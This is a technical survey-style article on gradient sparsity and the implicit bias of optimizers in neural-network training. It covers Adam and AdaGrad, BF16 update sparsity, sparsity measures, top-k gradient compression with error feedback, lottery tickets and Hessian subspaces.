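# Sparsity of gradients during neural-network training and the inductive bias of stochastic gradient descent

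## What is meant by a sparse gradient

A neural network is a function whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes them a little at a time until the network's outputs fit the training data. Large language models have billions of parameters. When such a model learns something, nearly all of its parameters might change a little, or a small minority might account for most of the change.

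Two bodies of research use the word "sparse", which strictly describes a list of numbers that are mostly zero, but they often apply it to different lists. One consists of measurements, dating from about 2011, of how strong the training signal is for each parameter and which parameters differ before and after training. The other is a mathematical theory of why stochastic gradient descent, the basic training algorithm, sometimes arrives at a solution that relies on few features although nothing in the algorithm explicitly requires one.

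Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are trained in several stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The gradient and the step

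The loss $L(\theta)$ is a single number that measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_d)$ fits its data. The gradient $g$ is the list of the $d$ derivatives $g_i = \partial L / \partial \theta_i$. Each entry, or coordinate, gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one parameter increased and the others stayed put. Computing the gradient over all the data is expensive, so at each step the training program draws a small random sample, a minibatch, and uses the gradient on that sample. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) then subtracts a multiple of it from the parameters:

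$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate.

A model with ten parameters might have the gradient $g = (10, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$, which has no zero coordinates. With a learning rate of 0.01, SGD moves the first parameter by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.01.

Most language-model training uses a different rule. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, proposed an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient:

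$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1})$$

Each average moves a small part of the way toward the newest value. Adam then divides the first average by the square root of the second to get the step:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero: $\hat m_t = m_t/(1-\beta_1^t)$, and likewise for $v$ with $\beta_2$. The suggested settings are $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, where $\epsilon$ only prevents division by zero. On the first step $\hat m_1 = g$ and $\hat v_1 = g^2$, so the fraction is the gradient divided by its own size, which is plus or minus one. Adam's first step therefore moves all ten parameters of the example by the same amount, the learning rate. *signSGD* (Bernstein, Wang and colleagues,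 2018) shows more generally that Adam uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate when neither average keeps any memory of past gradients ($\beta_1 = \beta_2 = 0$).

Adam's later steps depend on past gradients. A parameter whose gradient keeps the same value keeps moving by about $\eta$ per step. If the gradient keeps flipping sign, the average of the gradients stays near zero while the average of their squares does not, so the parameter hardly moves. If the gradient has been zero for thousands of steps and then takes a single non-zero value, the parameter moves by about 3.2 times the learning rate at the default settings, however small that value is, as long as it is well above $\epsilon$. Adam also keeps moving a parameter for some steps after its gradient has gone to zero, because the average of past gradients fades gradually.

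The optimizer also affects how much of the decrease in loss comes from the large coordinate. To first order, a step $\Delta$ changes the loss by $\sum_i g_i \Delta_i$. Under SGD, coordinate $i$ contributes $-\eta g_i^2$, so the first parameter accounts for 100/109, or 91.7%, of the decrease. On Adam's first step, coordinate $i$ contributes $-\eta |g_i|$, and the first parameter's share drops to 10/19, about 53%.

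### Stored changes and learned solutions

An optimizer step changes the model only once the computer stores the result, and computers store numbers with limited precision. The traditional format, FP32, uses 32 bits per number: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the magnitude, and 23 for the fraction, which sets the detail. BF16 keeps the eight exponent bits but cuts the fraction to seven, so it covers nearly the same range of magnitudes with much less precision. In *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019) trained image, speech, translation and recommendation models with BF16 and matched FP32 results without retuning, but they applied the weight updates to an FP32 copy of the weights. *ZipCCL* (Lin, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes BF16 as the most commonly used format in language-model training, with optimizer updates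 still kept in FP32.

BF16 weights can stay unchanged even when the gradient and the step are both non-zero, because a small step may not reach the next value BF16 can represent. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that during reinforcement learning of models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, fewer than 1% of gradient coordinates were exactly zero, yet about 99% of the weights had the same BF16 value before and after a step.

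The usual statistic for stored changes is update sparsity, the fraction of the $n$ parameters whose stored value is the same at two moments:

$$\text{sparsity}(\theta^0, \theta^1) = 1 - \frac{\lVert \theta^1 - \theta^0 \rVert_0}{n}$$

Here $\lVert \cdot \rVert_0$ counts non-zero entries. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the formula to a model before and after a full run of reinforcement learning, whereas Miahi and Belilovsky apply it to consecutive steps. The two figures can differ widely because different weights may change at different steps. The result also depends on which copy of the weights one compares. As *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out, updating an FP32 master copy can change every coordinate, while updating BF16 weights directly loses small changes to rounding.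 The test for whether a weight has changed also varies, and *The Path Not Taken* (2025) replaces plain comparison with a test designed around BF16.

Sparse updates do not necessarily produce a sparse model. If training changes only 1% of the weights in a dense pretrained network, the network remains dense. Conversely, a small network that starts from random weights can change every weight and still reach a sparse solution, with all but three weights at zero. In the theoretical literature, "sparse" usually describes the final predictor, meaning that it depends on few coordinates or features.

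A large network can fit its training data in many ways, all with the same training loss, so something other than the loss must determine which solution training reaches. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, defines implicit regularization, another name for implicit bias, as the preference among these solutions that comes from the algorithm, initialization, parameterization and training path when the objective contains no explicit penalty. According to the book, the preferred solution is not guaranteed to do well on new data.

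The ten-coordinate gradient above can illustrate implicit bias. Suppose a linear model predicts $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_{10} x_{10}$, and its training set is a single example with inputs $x = (10, 1, \dots, 1)$ and target 109. With squared loss, the gradient is a multiple of $x$ at every step, so it always has the same shape as in the earlier example. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the training example, since there is one equation in ten unknowns. Gradient descent from $w = 0$ can move only along $x$, so it converges to $w = (10, 1, \dots, 1)$, the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. *Deep learning* (2021) explains that gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution in linear regression generally. Adam from the same start changes all ten weights equally and, with a decaying learning rate, converges to about 5.74 for each. The weights $(10.9, 0, \dots, 0)$ also fit the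 example and use a single input, but neither algorithm finds them.

A gradient can be heavily concentrated at every step of training without leading to a sparse solution. The optimizer affects both the path of training and the solution it reaches. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) derives the bias of gradient descent in classification and shows that switching to Adam changes it.

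### Where exact zeros come from

Some gradient coordinates are zero because the parameter had no part in the computation. The most common cause is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. For a single token, the gradient of a weight leading out of the unit is the unit's output multiplied by a signal propagated back from the loss, so it is zero when the output is zero. The weights leading into the unit also have zero gradient, because a small change in them would leave the output at zero.

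In *BitSparse*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter language model that uses squared ReLU, and found that 92.7% of activations were zero on average. In a much smaller model that they trained from scratch, the share rose from about 50% to 82% during training. But little of this sparsity remains in the gradient of a whole minibatch, because a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens and, as they note, different tokens activate different channels. If each unit were independently active on 7.3% of tokens, fewer than one unit in a thousand would be zero on all of a hundred tokens. Real units are not independent or equally active, so some stay at zero for longer, but a minibatch can contain many thousands of tokens.

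Words that don't appear in the training batch are a more durable source of zeros in the gradient. A language model's embedding table has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary, and the model uses a row only where its token occurs. *Dr. Post-Training* (2026) writes the gradient of row $v$ as the sum of the incoming signals at the positions where token $v$ appears, so the gradient is zero for every token that does not appear. For the embedding tables of advertising and recommendation models, *Sparsity-Preserving Differentially Private Training of Large Embedding Models* (2023) notes that when each example has one value per feature, the number of non-zero gradient rows is at most the batch size, which is typically orders of magnitude smaller than the number of rows in the table. That paper uses "gradient sparsity" in the strict sense, the fraction of coordinates that are zero. Some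 language models also use the embedding table as their output layer, and in those models every row receives some gradient because the model assigns every token some probability.

Gradients can also be sparse in mixture-of-experts models, which divide certain layers into many sub-networks, called experts, and use a router to pick a few of them for each token. *Router Drift Control* (2026) derives the gradients and finds that an expert the router did not select for a token, and that expert's router score, both get exactly zero gradient from that token. The expert may still receive gradient from other tokens in the batch.

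Outside these cases, exact zeros are rare. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that current models typically use smooth activation functions, SiLU or GELU, which make many activations close to zero but not exactly zero. The corresponding weights get small gradients. Each gradient coordinate also sums contributions from thousands of tokens, which almost never cancel exactly.

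### Four measures

When a gradient has few exact zeros, the interesting property is concentration, meaning that a small share of its coordinates accounts for a large share of its size. Counting zeros, the simplest statistic, cannot detect this.

$$Z(g) = \#\{\, i : g_i = 0 \,\}$$

Hurley and Rickard (2008) reviewed fifteen measures of sparsity in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They judged the count of nonzero entries unsuited to most practical uses, because it treats an infinitesimal value like a large one, and completely inappropriate when there is noise. Counting values below a threshold helps only if the threshold is well chosen.

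A second measure is the share of the squared norm that the $k$ largest coordinates hold:

$$S_k(g) = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k} g_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2}$$

When all coordinates are equal, $S_k$ takes its lowest possible value, $k/d$. $S_k$ is the natural statistic when machines send each other only the largest coordinates. *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning* (2019) sets $k$ at a thousandth of the coordinates and argues from histograms that the top $k$ hold nearly all of the norm. However, its histograms show the gradient plus whatever earlier steps left unsent, not the fresh gradient alone. The weakness of $S_k$ is that the choice of $k$, or of the share to be reached, is free, and the result can depend heavily on it. In one of the two training protocols that *Dynamical Batching* (2026) compares, the set of weights carrying a change grew about fourfold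 when the required share of energy rose from 50% to 90%, though the ranking of the protocols stayed the same.

The other two measures need no threshold. One divides the Euclidean norm by the sum of absolute values:

$$r(g) = \frac{\lVert g \rVert_2}{\lVert g \rVert_1} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

It runs from $1/\sqrt{d}$, when all coordinates are equal, to 1, when a single coordinate holds everything. The participation ratio comes from quantum mechanics, where physicists use it to describe how localized an electron is:

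$$PR(g) = \frac{\left(\sum_i g_i^2\right)^2}{\sum_i g_i^4}$$

It runs from 1 to $d$ and reads as an effective number of coordinates. For the ten-coordinate example, the sum of squares is 109, the sum of absolute values is 19 and the sum of fourth powers is 10,009, which gives these values:

| Measure | One 10 and nine 1s | Ten equal values | One non-zero value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of zeros | 0 | 0 | 9 |
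| Share of squared norm in the top coordinate | 91.7% | 10% | 100% |
| Euclidean norm over sum of absolute values | 0.55 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Participation ratio | 1.19 | 10 | 1 |

The example has the same count of zeros as a perfectly even gradient, but its participation ratio is close to that of a gradient with a single nonzero coordinate. The norm ratio places it between these extremes because it does not square the entries before comparing them, which gives the nine small entries more weight. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (Mehouachi and Jabari, 2025) uses both the participation ratio formula above and a second version, $(\lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2)^2$, which equals $1/r^2$ and comes to 3.31 for the example. Interpreting a reported participation ratio therefore requires knowing which formula was used and which gradient it was applied to. In that paper,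 the gradients are taken with respect to the input image, not the weights.

The number of coordinates also affects these measures. Joining two copies of the example into a vector of twenty coordinates raises the participation ratio to 2.37 and lowers the norm ratio to 0.39, although the proportions have not changed. Bernstein and colleagues remove this effect by dividing by $d$ in their measure of gradient density, $\lVert g \rVert_1^2 / (d \lVert g \rVert_2^2)$, which is 1 for an even vector, $1/d$ for a single spike and 0.33 for the example. By that measure, they found gradients dense throughout the training of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, which rules out extreme concentration. Miahi and Belilovsky also call their gradients dense, but they mean only that the coordinates are not zero, which is compatible with any degree of concentration.

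A general description of the distribution can be just as ambiguous. Lin and colleagues report that gradients in language-model training are approximately Gaussian or log-normal. Neither distribution produces exact zeros, but the two can differ greatly in how concentrated the squared norm is. If the coordinates are Gaussian with mean zero, the largest 1% by absolute value hold about 8% of the squared norm, and the participation ratio is a third of $d$, so there is hardly any concentration. If the absolute values are log-normal and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 2, the largest 1% hold about 95%.

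### Coordinates and directions

All of these measures depend on the coordinate axes, one per parameter. Gradients can also be concentrated in a few directions of parameter space, each of which may mix every coordinate. With ten parameters, the vector $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$ is spread as evenly as possible over the coordinates, but if every gradient in a training run is a multiple of it, the whole run stays on one line. If each step's gradient instead has a single nonzero coordinate, different each time, every gradient is as sparse as possible, but ten steps cover all ten dimensions.

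Any single gradient lies along one direction, its own, so concentration in directions means something only relative to directions chosen on other grounds. *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (2018) takes them from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, whose leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. If $g_{\text{top}}$ is the part of the gradient that lies in the space spanned by the top $k$ of them, the share is

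$$f_{\text{top}} = \frac{\lVert g_{\text{top}} \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2}$$

In networks trained with plain SGD, this share, computed from the gradient and Hessian on the entire training set, started small and quickly grew to nearly 1. The formula matches that of $S_k$, with eigenvectors in place of parameters. A value near 1 gives no information about how many weights receive a large gradient, since one eigenvector can have non-zero entries for all of them.

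If one rotates the parameter space, SGD takes the same path in the new coordinates, but Adam's path changes because it rescales each coordinate separately. *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent* (2020) studies this dependence on the axes for sign-based steps on simple quadratic losses, and rotates the eigenvectors away from the axes to see when such steps beat gradient descent. Selective training also depends on the axes. A mask, which fixes in advance which parameters may change and freezes the rest, can exploit a gradient concentrated in a few coordinates, but not one concentrated in a few directions that mix all the weights.

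## 2011 to 2018: rare features and compressed gradients

### A learning rate for each feature

In linear models for text classification, almost every entry of the gradient is exactly zero. Such a model typically has one weight for every word or word pair in a large vocabulary, and each input is 1 if the text contains that word or pair and 0 if it does not. The gradient of a weight is its input multiplied by a factor that all the weights share, so the weight for any word missing from the text has a gradient of zero.

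Duchi, Hazan and Singer (2011) introduced the optimizer AdaGrad for data with rare features in *Adaptive Subgradient Methods for Online Learning and Stochastic Optimization*. They observed that infrequent features are often highly informative and that a single learning rate suits them poorly. The usual schedule shrinks the learning rate as $\eta/\sqrt{t}$, where $t$ counts training steps, so that the weights settle down. With this schedule, the learning rate for a word that first appears at step 10,000 is one hundredth of the rate at step 1, although the model has learned nothing about that word yet.

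AdaGrad divides each gradient coordinate by the square root of the sum of its own past squares:

$$\theta_{t+1,i} = \theta_{t,i} - \eta\, \frac{g_{t,i}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau=1}^{t} g_{\tau,i}^2}}$$

If a word's gradient is plus or minus one whenever the word is present, AdaGrad's sum of squared gradients is $n$ at the word's $n$-th appearance and the step size is $\eta/\sqrt{n}$, however late in training that appearance comes. When the word is absent, AdaGrad changes neither the sum nor the word's weight, whereas Adam can still change the weight.

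Duchi and colleagues constructed a case that shows how large the difference between gradient descent and AdaGrad can be. Each example contains a single feature, with value plus or minus one, and the correct weight for every feature is 1. The loss on an example is the amount by which the model's score falls short of 1 on the correct side. The first feature appears in each of the first 10,000 steps, and after that the others appear at random. With $\eta = 1$, gradient descent by then takes steps of at most 0.01, so each remaining weight needs at least 100 appearances to get from 0 to 1 and accumulates a total loss of about 50. AdaGrad moves each weight from 0 to 1 the first time its feature appears, for a total loss of 1 per weight.

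They also proved a general guarantee on regret, which is the total loss during training minus the total loss of the best fixed weights. Let $a_i = \sqrt{\sum_t g_{t,i}^2}$ be the accumulated gradient size of coordinate $i$ over the whole run. If all weights stay between −1 and 1, the upper bounds on regret are

$$\text{AdaGrad: } 2\sqrt{2}\, \sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i \qquad\qquad \text{gradient descent: } 2\sqrt{2}\, \sqrt{d}\, \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i^2}$$

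The two bounds are equal when every coordinate has accumulated the same amount. Otherwise AdaGrad's is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ times the norm ratio $r$ of the vector $a$, so its advantage grows as the accumulated gradient becomes concentrated in fewer coordinates. If feature $i$ appears with probability proportional to $1/i^2$, AdaGrad's bound grows with the number of features as $\log d$ and gradient descent's as $\sqrt{d}$. For two million features, these are about 15 and 1,400, ignoring constant factors.

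In the experiments the gains were much smaller. Duchi and colleagues classified about 800,000 Reuters news articles into four categories, using some two million features, of which most articles had fewer than 5,000. After a single pass through the data, a non-adaptive method called regularized dual averaging had test error rates of 5.1%, 6.4%, 4.6% and 3.7% on the four categories, and its AdaGrad version had 4.4%, 5.3%, 4.0% and 3.5%. AdaGrad also cut the error rate on handwritten digits from 10.8% to 6.6%, although the features there were not sparse. It therefore does not need exact zeros to help. This fits its guarantee, which depends only on how unevenly the gradient accumulates. The AdaGrad text classifiers were sparse, with 6% to 28% of their weights non-zero, but this came from an explicit penalty on the absolute size of the weights, not from implicit bias.

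Adam replaced AdaGrad's growing sum of squared gradients with a decaying average, and researchers later linked part of Adam's advantage over SGD in language models to rare words.

### Sending only the large coordinates

Neural-network gradients contain few exact zeros, but engineers who trained networks on several machines still wanted to treat most of the gradient as zero, because sending all of it took a lot of bandwidth. In data-parallel training, each worker holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own minibatch. The workers then exchange gradients so that every copy takes the same step. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million parameters, each worker sends 97 MB at every step.

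Strom (2015), in *Scalable distributed DNN training using commodity GPU cloud computing*, updated each weight at its own rate instead of updating all of them after every minibatch. A worker sent a gradient value only if it exceeded a fixed threshold. On a speech recognition network, this cut communication by three orders of magnitude with no loss in accuracy or convergence rate. But a good threshold is hard to choose, and the best value can change during training.

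Aji and Heafield (2017), in *Sparse Communication for Distributed Gradient Descent*, fixed the proportion instead, holding back the smallest 99% of gradient values by magnitude. They trained a Romanian-to-English translation model with 119 million parameters on four GPUs. The GPUs exchanged 50 times less data, and the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human reference translations, fell from 34.51 to 34.40. Holding back 99.9% gave a worse score. A small digit classifier trained successfully at every setting they tried.

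Aji and Heafield attributed the concentration in the translation model partly to rare words, the same kind of rare feature that motivated AdaGrad. Three large embedding matrices held most of the parameters, and a minibatch contains only a small fraction of the vocabulary. They did not think rare words fully explained the concentration, since the model's other matrices also differed in scale. A single threshold for the whole network worked poorly unless they added layer normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network on a similar scale. The way a network scales its layers therefore partly determines which coordinates count as large.

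### Error feedback

Aji and Heafield found that simply setting the small values to zero damaged convergence. In their method, as in most later ones, each worker kept the values it had not sent and added them to its next gradient. This is error feedback. With top-k sparsification, which sends the $k$ coordinates of largest magnitude, a step has four parts:

1. The worker multiplies its new gradient by the learning rate and adds it to its memory: $u_t = m_t + \eta_t g_t$.
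2. It selects the $k$ largest coordinates of the sum: $s_t = \text{top}_k(u_t)$.
3. It sends them, and the model takes the step $\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - s_t$. With several workers, the step is the average of what they sent.
4. It keeps the rest: $m_{t+1} = u_t - s_t$.

In an example with two parameters, the gradient is constant at $(10, 1)$, the learning rate is 1, $k = 1$, and ties go to the first coordinate.

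| Step | Memory plus new gradient | Sent | Left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (10, 2) | (10, 0) | (0, 2) |
| 10 | (10, 10) | (10, 0) | (0, 10) |
| 11 | (10, 11) | (0, 11) | (10, 0) |
| 12 | (20, 1) | (20, 0) | (0, 1) |

The worker first sends the small coordinate at step 11, when it sends all 11 accumulated units at once, and the pattern then repeats every 11 steps. Ordinary SGD would have moved the parameters by $(110, 11)$ over those 11 steps. Top-k with memory has moved them by $(100, 11)$ and sends the missing 10 at the next step. Without memory, top-k would have moved them by $(110, 0)$, and the second parameter would never move.

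In *Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Loroch, Pfreundt and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers in this memoryless way, permanently discarding all gradient values below a threshold. LeNet, a small digit classifier, still learned with almost 100% of its gradient removed. But AlexNet, a larger image classifier, lost accuracy steadily as the threshold rose, and ResNet-50 reached only 80% of its normal accuracy when 85% of its gradient was zero.

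With memory, ResNet-50 can do without far more of each exchange. In *Deep Gradient Compression* (2017), Lin, Han and colleagues reported that 99.9% of the gradient exchange in distributed SGD was redundant. They sent the top 0.1% of each layer's values and compared the results with ordinary training:

| Model and data | Gradient size | Compression | Result, ordinary training | Result, compressed |
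|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet photographs | 232.56 MB to 0.39 MB | 597× | 58.17% accuracy | 58.20% accuracy |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 97.49 MB to 0.35 MB | 277× | 75.96% accuracy | 76.15% accuracy |
| Two-layer recurrent language model, Penn Treebank | 194.68 MB to 0.42 MB | 462× | perplexity 72.30 | perplexity 72.24 |
| DeepSpeech, LibriSpeech recordings | 488.08 MB to 0.74 MB | 608× | 9.45% word errors | 9.06% word errors |

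Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts text, so lower is better. The compression falls short of 1,000-fold because a worker must also send the position of each value. With 32 bits for the value and 16 for the position, the maximum is about 667-fold.

Plain error feedback was not enough for these results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it lowered ResNet-110's accuracy by one percentage point with four GPUs, but did not lower it with eight. One cause was momentum, which makes each step a fading sum of past gradients. A gradient waiting in memory misses this build-up, so the method stored the momentum-weighted sum instead of the raw gradient. Another cause was staleness. At 99.9% sparsity most parameters received an update only every 600 to 1,000 steps, and by then the gradient came from an older version of the model. The method therefore cleared each coordinate's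 momentum when it sent that coordinate's update. It also raised the sparsity in stages from 75% to 99.9% over the first epochs, because the network changes quickly early in training and delays do more harm then.

### Why training still converges

Top-k always removes at least a guaranteed share of what is waiting. For any vector $u$ with $d$ coordinates,

$$\lVert u - \text{top}_k(u) \rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right) \lVert u \rVert^2$$

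The average of the $k$ largest squared coordinates is at least the average of all $d$, so they make up at least $k/d$ of the squared norm. Top-k therefore leaves out at most a fraction $1 - k/d$, which is the fraction that choosing $k$ coordinates at random leaves out on average. This bound is a worst case that assumes no concentration. For the vector $(10, 1)$ with $k = 1$, the bound is one half, but top-k leaves out only 1/101, or about 1%.

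Stich, Cordonnier and Jaggi (2018), in *Sparsified SGD with Memory*, used this bound to prove that SGD with error feedback converges at the same rate as ordinary SGD. Their proof compares the real weights with a hypothetical set that receives every gradient in full as soon as the worker computes it. The two sets differ by exactly the contents of the memory, so they had to show that the memory stays small.

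Each compression leaves at most a fraction $1 - k/d$ of the memory's squared norm, or roughly $1 - k/2d$ of the norm itself, and each new gradient adds at most about $\eta G$, where $G$ bounds the size of a gradient. These effects balance when the memory's norm is around $(2d/k)\,\eta G$. The learning rate shrinks roughly as $1/t$, so the memory shrinks too, and its contribution to the final error falls as $1/T^2$ over $T$ steps. The error from random sampling, which ordinary SGD also has, falls only as $1/T$, so it dominates after on the order of $(d/k)\sqrt{\kappa}$ steps, where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the upper to the lower bound on the curvature of the loss.

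This argument depends on memory. A worker that keeps $k$ random coordinates of a $d$-dimensional gradient and discards the rest must multiply the kept ones by $d/k$ to get the right gradient on average, and the bound on the variance grows by the same factor. Training can then need $d/k$ times as many steps.

The theorem covers training on one machine with a strongly convex loss, which is bowl-shaped with a single minimum. Neural-network losses are not convex, but the paper's experiments used logistic regression, which satisfies the assumptions. On a dense dataset with 2,000 features, sending only the single largest coordinate cut communication about a thousandfold. On Reuters articles, where SGD could already skip coordinates that were exactly zero, sending ten coordinates cut it only about tenfold.

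Neither the theorem nor the experiments with memory show that the small coordinates are unnecessary, because in all of them the small coordinates are eventually applied. Lin and colleagues state that their method sends all of the gradients over time. They explain that waiting does little harm because summing a coordinate's gradient over $T$ steps is like computing it on a batch $T$ times larger. A coordinate may be small because it is mostly noise, and summing averages some of that noise away. On this explanation, top-k shows that many weights can change less often, but it leaves open whether they could stay frozen. Testing that would require a mask that freezes the same 99.9% of weights throughout training.

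### Top-k and random choice

Top-k and random selection of coordinates have the same worst-case bound but perform very differently in practice. *Understanding Top-k Sparsification in Distributed Deep Learning* found that with 16 workers each sending a thousandth of the coordinates, top-k nearly matched ordinary SGD on three image classifiers. Random selection was much slower, and on ImageNet it did not converge, even with the same error feedback.

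The paper looked for the reason in the distribution of gradient values, which it plotted for six image, text and speech networks with between 60,000 and 66 million parameters. All the histograms were bell-shaped, with most values close to zero. The paper used this shape to derive a tighter bound, in which top-k leaves out at most $(1 - k/d)^2$ of the squared norm. When $k$ is a thousandth of $d$, this bound guarantees only that top-k captures 0.2% of the squared norm instead of 0.1%. The estimated number of steps needed to catch up with ordinary SGD falls to about a quarter, which is too small a reduction to explain why one method trains and the other fails.

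If the largest thousandth of the coordinates hold nearly all of the gradient's squared norm, as the paper argues, the distribution must have much heavier tails than a Gaussian. Heavy tails would explain the gap well, because random selection delays the few dominant coordinates as long as all the others.

Keeping only the largest gradient values (top-k) is not always best. Barnes, Inan and colleagues (2020), in *rTop-k*, modeled gradients as sparse and skewed and derived a scheme that combines top-k with random selection. It consistently beat either method alone on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Penn Treebank. Stich and colleagues also found that top-k lost its advantage when many processor cores updated the same weights in shared memory, possibly because the cores kept choosing the same coordinates and overwriting one another's updates.

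### Use in pretraining

Top-k with error feedback has since been used in language-model pretraining to compress changes in weights rather than gradients. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) presented SparseLoCo, in which each worker trains alone for 15 steps with AdamW, a variant of Adam. The total change in the worker's weights, called a pseudo-gradient, is the sum of 15 optimizer steps that AdamW has already rescaled. The worker adds its error-feedback memory to the pseudo-gradient and sends the largest values from every block of 4,096, each rounded to two bits.

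The SparseLoCo experiments used a 512-million-parameter model, 10 billion training tokens and eight workers. Ordinary AdamW training reached a loss of 2.69 and sent 1.02 GB at each of 2,445 exchanges, or about 2.5 TB in total. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 and sent 3.12% of the coordinates, or 17 MB, at each of 163 exchanges, for a total of about 2.8 GB. With only 0.78% of the coordinates sent, its loss was 2.79. The method also worked on models from 178 million to 2 billion parameters, and *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) builds on it.

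Compression sometimes improved the model. In a simpler version of the same setup, top-k with error feedback gave a lower loss than sending everything, while choosing entries at random gave a slightly higher one. Sarfi and colleagues think the error-feedback memory acts as momentum between exchanges. Consistent with this, removing the usual momentum from the uncompressed method raised its loss from 2.760 to 2.868. When each worker instead kept its own momentum and subtracted the largest 25% of entries from it after every exchange, the loss was still 2.761. If they are right, the improvement came partly from the small values that the workers held back and carried forward.

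SparseLoCo's memory also fades by 5% between exchanges, so it does not deliver everything. In the example with the constant gradient $(10, 1)$, the worker would send the small coordinate at the 14th exchange, but as 10.25 instead of 14. If the large coordinate were 30, the small one could never build up to more than 20, so the worker would never send it. A fading memory can therefore permanently discard a small, steady signal, which cannot happen with the full memory that Stich and colleagues analyzed. In reinforcement learning, most BF16 weights stay the same after a step, and a sender can skip them without losing anything.

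## 2018 to 2020: measuring where the gradient is large

Top-k compression still applies small gradient values, but later, so it cannot show whether a network could learn without updating most of its weights. Between 2018 and 2020, several groups measured which weights or directions matter most during training. Some of them, and a later group that reran one of the tests, also checked whether learning happens where the gradient is large, and found that it often does not.

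### Subnetworks that train alone

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained networks under a fixed mask. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give a dense network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up smallest in absolute value, which means fixing them at zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved starting values and train this smaller network alone.

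Repeating the cycle and removing about 20% of the remaining weights each time works better than removing many weights at once. After seven rounds, about 21% of the weights remain.

The hypothesis is that dense, randomly initialized networks contain a "winning ticket", a subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy after at most the same number of training steps. In a digit classifier with 266,000 weights, the subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the full network. The subnetwork with 13.5% of the weights had a test accuracy more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and accuracy fell back to the full network's level at 3.6% of the weights.

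The starting values mattered as well as the choice of connections. When Frankle and Carbin kept the mask but drew new random weights, accuracy began to drop below the full network's once only 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the winning tickets. The tickets' weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so the tickets' success was not simply a result of starting close to their final values.

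This is evidence that a small set of weights can be enough. It is weaker evidence about where the gradient is large, because the procedure selects weights by their final size without using the gradient. It also sets the excluded weights to zero, while selective training of a pretrained model freezes them at useful values. Finding the mask also requires training the dense network first. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that SGD on a dense network mainly trains a well-initialized subnetwork, but said they had not tested this.

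Their experiments covered only small image datasets. On two deeper networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, they found winning tickets only when they raised the learning rate gradually at the start of training, and for ResNet-18 no setting worked at the usual rate of 0.1. The search also takes a lot of computation, since it can require training a network 15 times or more. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) still listed efficiency and scalability as open issues.

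### Directions of high curvature

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* examined whether the gradient is concentrated in a few directions, rather than in a few individual weights. The directions it used are the $k$ eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with the largest eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along its eigenvector. Soon after training began, nearly all of the gradient's squared norm lay in $g_{\text{top}}$, the gradient's projection onto the span of these eigenvectors.

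The smallest network in the main experiments, with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, has about 90,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 8 billion entries. The Lanczos method, a standard algorithm, finds the leading eigenvectors without storing those entries. It needs only a series of products $Hv$, each computed by differentiating the single number $g^\top v$.

The number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes in the task. A digit classifier had ten, but only two when the researchers relabeled the digits as odd or even. When they shuffled the ten labels at random, it had ten again. After about the first hundred steps, the space spanned by the top ten eigenvectors stayed roughly the same over long stretches of training, while the space spanned by the next ten kept changing.

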